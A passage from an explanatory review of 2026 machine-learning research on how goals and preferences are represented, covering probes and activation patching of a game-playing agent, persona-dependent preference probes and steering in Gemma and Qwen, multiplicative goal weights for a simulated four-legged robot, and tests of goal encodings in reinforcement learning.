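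Habits from training may also interfere with a goal in the prompt. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Probes can't show whether the model uses the map they decode, so Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, replacing activations with those from runs in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Patching all layers did change it, but according to the main text, only at the tokens of the map in the prompt or just before the action. An appendix reports success at all layers without this restriction. Success at the prompt map's tokens is unsurprising, since replacing all their activations is much the same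 as giving the model another map. The causal role of the map decoded at the end of the prompt remains unproven.

### Preferences that follow a persona

A preference ranks possible outcomes rather than specifying one to reach. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave a language model two tasks and let it choose which to do. From these choices, they calculated a number for each task, called its *utility*, and trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The predictions were only slightly worse on topics missing from the training set.

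The researchers then used prompts to change the model's preferences, while keeping the probe fixed. After the prompt "you adore cheese", the model chose tasks about cheese more often, and the probe's scores for those tasks rose. Across such prompts and their negations, changes in the model's choices and in the probe's scores had a correlation of about 0.95 on the targeted tasks. The correlation was still 0.86 when the prompt conflicted with another preference, as when a model told to hate cheese was offered a maths problem about cheese.

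They also tested an "evil" persona. For 500 harmful tasks and harmless versions of them, they gave the model a response that carried out the task and read the probe at the end. In Gemma, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones by default, but 1.15 higher with the evil persona. The persona must have interacted with the content of the tasks before the probed layer, because shifting every score equally would have left the harmless tasks ahead.

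As a control, they trained a probe on a separate text-encoding model that received the same conversations. With the evil persona, this probe still scored harmful tasks lower, but the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01. Some of the change in Gemma could therefore come from the persona prompt altering the meaning of the text, rather than from a change in the model's preferences.

The probe also carried over to the evil persona's choices, but weakly. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default ones, and the original probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, explaining about 6% of their variance. In Qwen, a probe did not transfer at all between the default assistant and a sadistic persona acquired through further training. Preferences acquired through training may use different representations from prompted ones, but the two results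 also come from different models.

To test whether the probe's direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's weight vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. At layer 23 of Gemma, with the vector scaled to 6% of the length of a typical activation vector, this moved the chance of choosing the first task to about 99%, and reversing the signs moved it to about 1%. A random vector of the same length had no effect, and changing only one task's tokens had a weaker effect. Under six persona prompts, steering both tasks still moved the chance from about 5% to 95% on average.

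In Qwen, the same method produced no comparable effect, even though the probe was more accurate there. Gilg and colleagues suggest this may be because only some of Qwen's feedforward units process each token. In Gemma, the probe generalised best at layer 32, but the intervention worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. There may be too little computation left after the later layers to turn the added vector into a choice.

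Even the result for Gemma doesn't show that w represents how much the model likes a task. A vector that only marked which passage to respond to would also change the choice. But such a marker wouldn't obviously predict utilities from prompts that contain only one task, as w does. The same probe gives higher scores to true statements than to false ones, which suggests it detects a broader kind of approval.

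### Goals that multiply sub-policies

Engineers can also build in a multiplicative route for the goal. In *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints to walk in eight directions. Its network computes

action = G1(goal) × Y1(state) + G2(goal) × Y2(state) + …

Each Y is a *sub-policy*, which turns the robot's current state into commands for its joints. The goal determines only the weights G.

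Suppose Y1 and Y2 for one joint are 0.4 and −0.2 at one moment, and −0.3 and 0.5 a moment later. With weights of 1 and 0, the commands are 0.4 and −0.3. With the new goal's weights of 0.5 and 0.5, both commands are 0.1, so the first has fallen by 0.3 and the second has risen by 0.4. Adding a fixed vector to the commands would have changed both by the same amount, so it would be of little use for a robot whose legs swing back and forth.

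The robot could walk in directions between the ones it had practised, with only a small loss in performance. Scaling the weights changed its speed, although the researchers had trained it only on direction. The same weights combine several estimates of future reward, so the robot can adapt by adjusting only G. After a reward, each weight rises in proportion to the reward and to its component of the estimate.

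Capone and colleagues report that treating the goal as an ordinary input did not allow this kind of control, but don't show the results. A network with one layer of multiplicative components did learn faster than an ordinary two-layer network.

### Whether a better goal code improves control

If a network receives its goal as an input, its designers also have to choose how to encode the goal. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, propose describing a goal by the number of steps to it from every state. In a corridor of four squares, a goal at square 3 becomes (2, 1, 0, 1). They prove that this encoding contains enough information for an agent to act optimally, and report that a learned approximation improved performance on 20 tasks.

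Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether the accuracy of the distances matters. In simulated mazes they could calculate the distances exactly, from up to 256 reference points. Exact distances did no better overall than learned ones. In six of nine comparisons there was no clear difference, and the other three did not all favour the same code. Adding noise to the distances made no clear difference either, even when it partly reversed the order of the distant ones. The researchers also replaced the distances with random numbers, fixed for each cell of the maze. These are some of the success rates for a four-legged robot in a large maze:

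| Goal | Robot's own position | Success |
|---|---|---|
| raw observation | raw coordinates | 15.7% |
| learned distances | raw coordinates | 32.2% |
| exact distances | raw coordinates | 30.0% |
| random code | raw coordinates | 31.9% |
| raw observation | sines and cosines added | 71.0% |
| learned distances | sines and cosines added | 83.9% |

Sakib and colleagues conclude that the agent gets little more from the goal code than which cell is the goal. The code still matters, since the agent did about twice as well with any of the three codes as with the raw observation. The biases that an appended goal adds may explain this difference. With raw coordinates, if the rest of the observation is the same, a goal halfway between two others must get the average of their biases. A long random code lets the network learn nearly separate biases for each cell, as a one-hot cue does.

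Appending a random code for the robot's position to its state raised success by 39.6 points more than using the same code for the goal. Adding sines and cosines of the coordinates at random frequencies worked even better and didn't require a map of the maze.

The tests don't generally refute the claim by Park and colleagues, because they cover only navigation from coordinates, with agents trained on a fixed set of recorded movements. A random code also can't help with a goal cell missing from training, whereas distances might. How the network combined the goal with the state also mattered. Using attention instead of appending the goal raised success in the large maze by 23.2 points, although this advantage largely disappeared when the robot's position had its own code.
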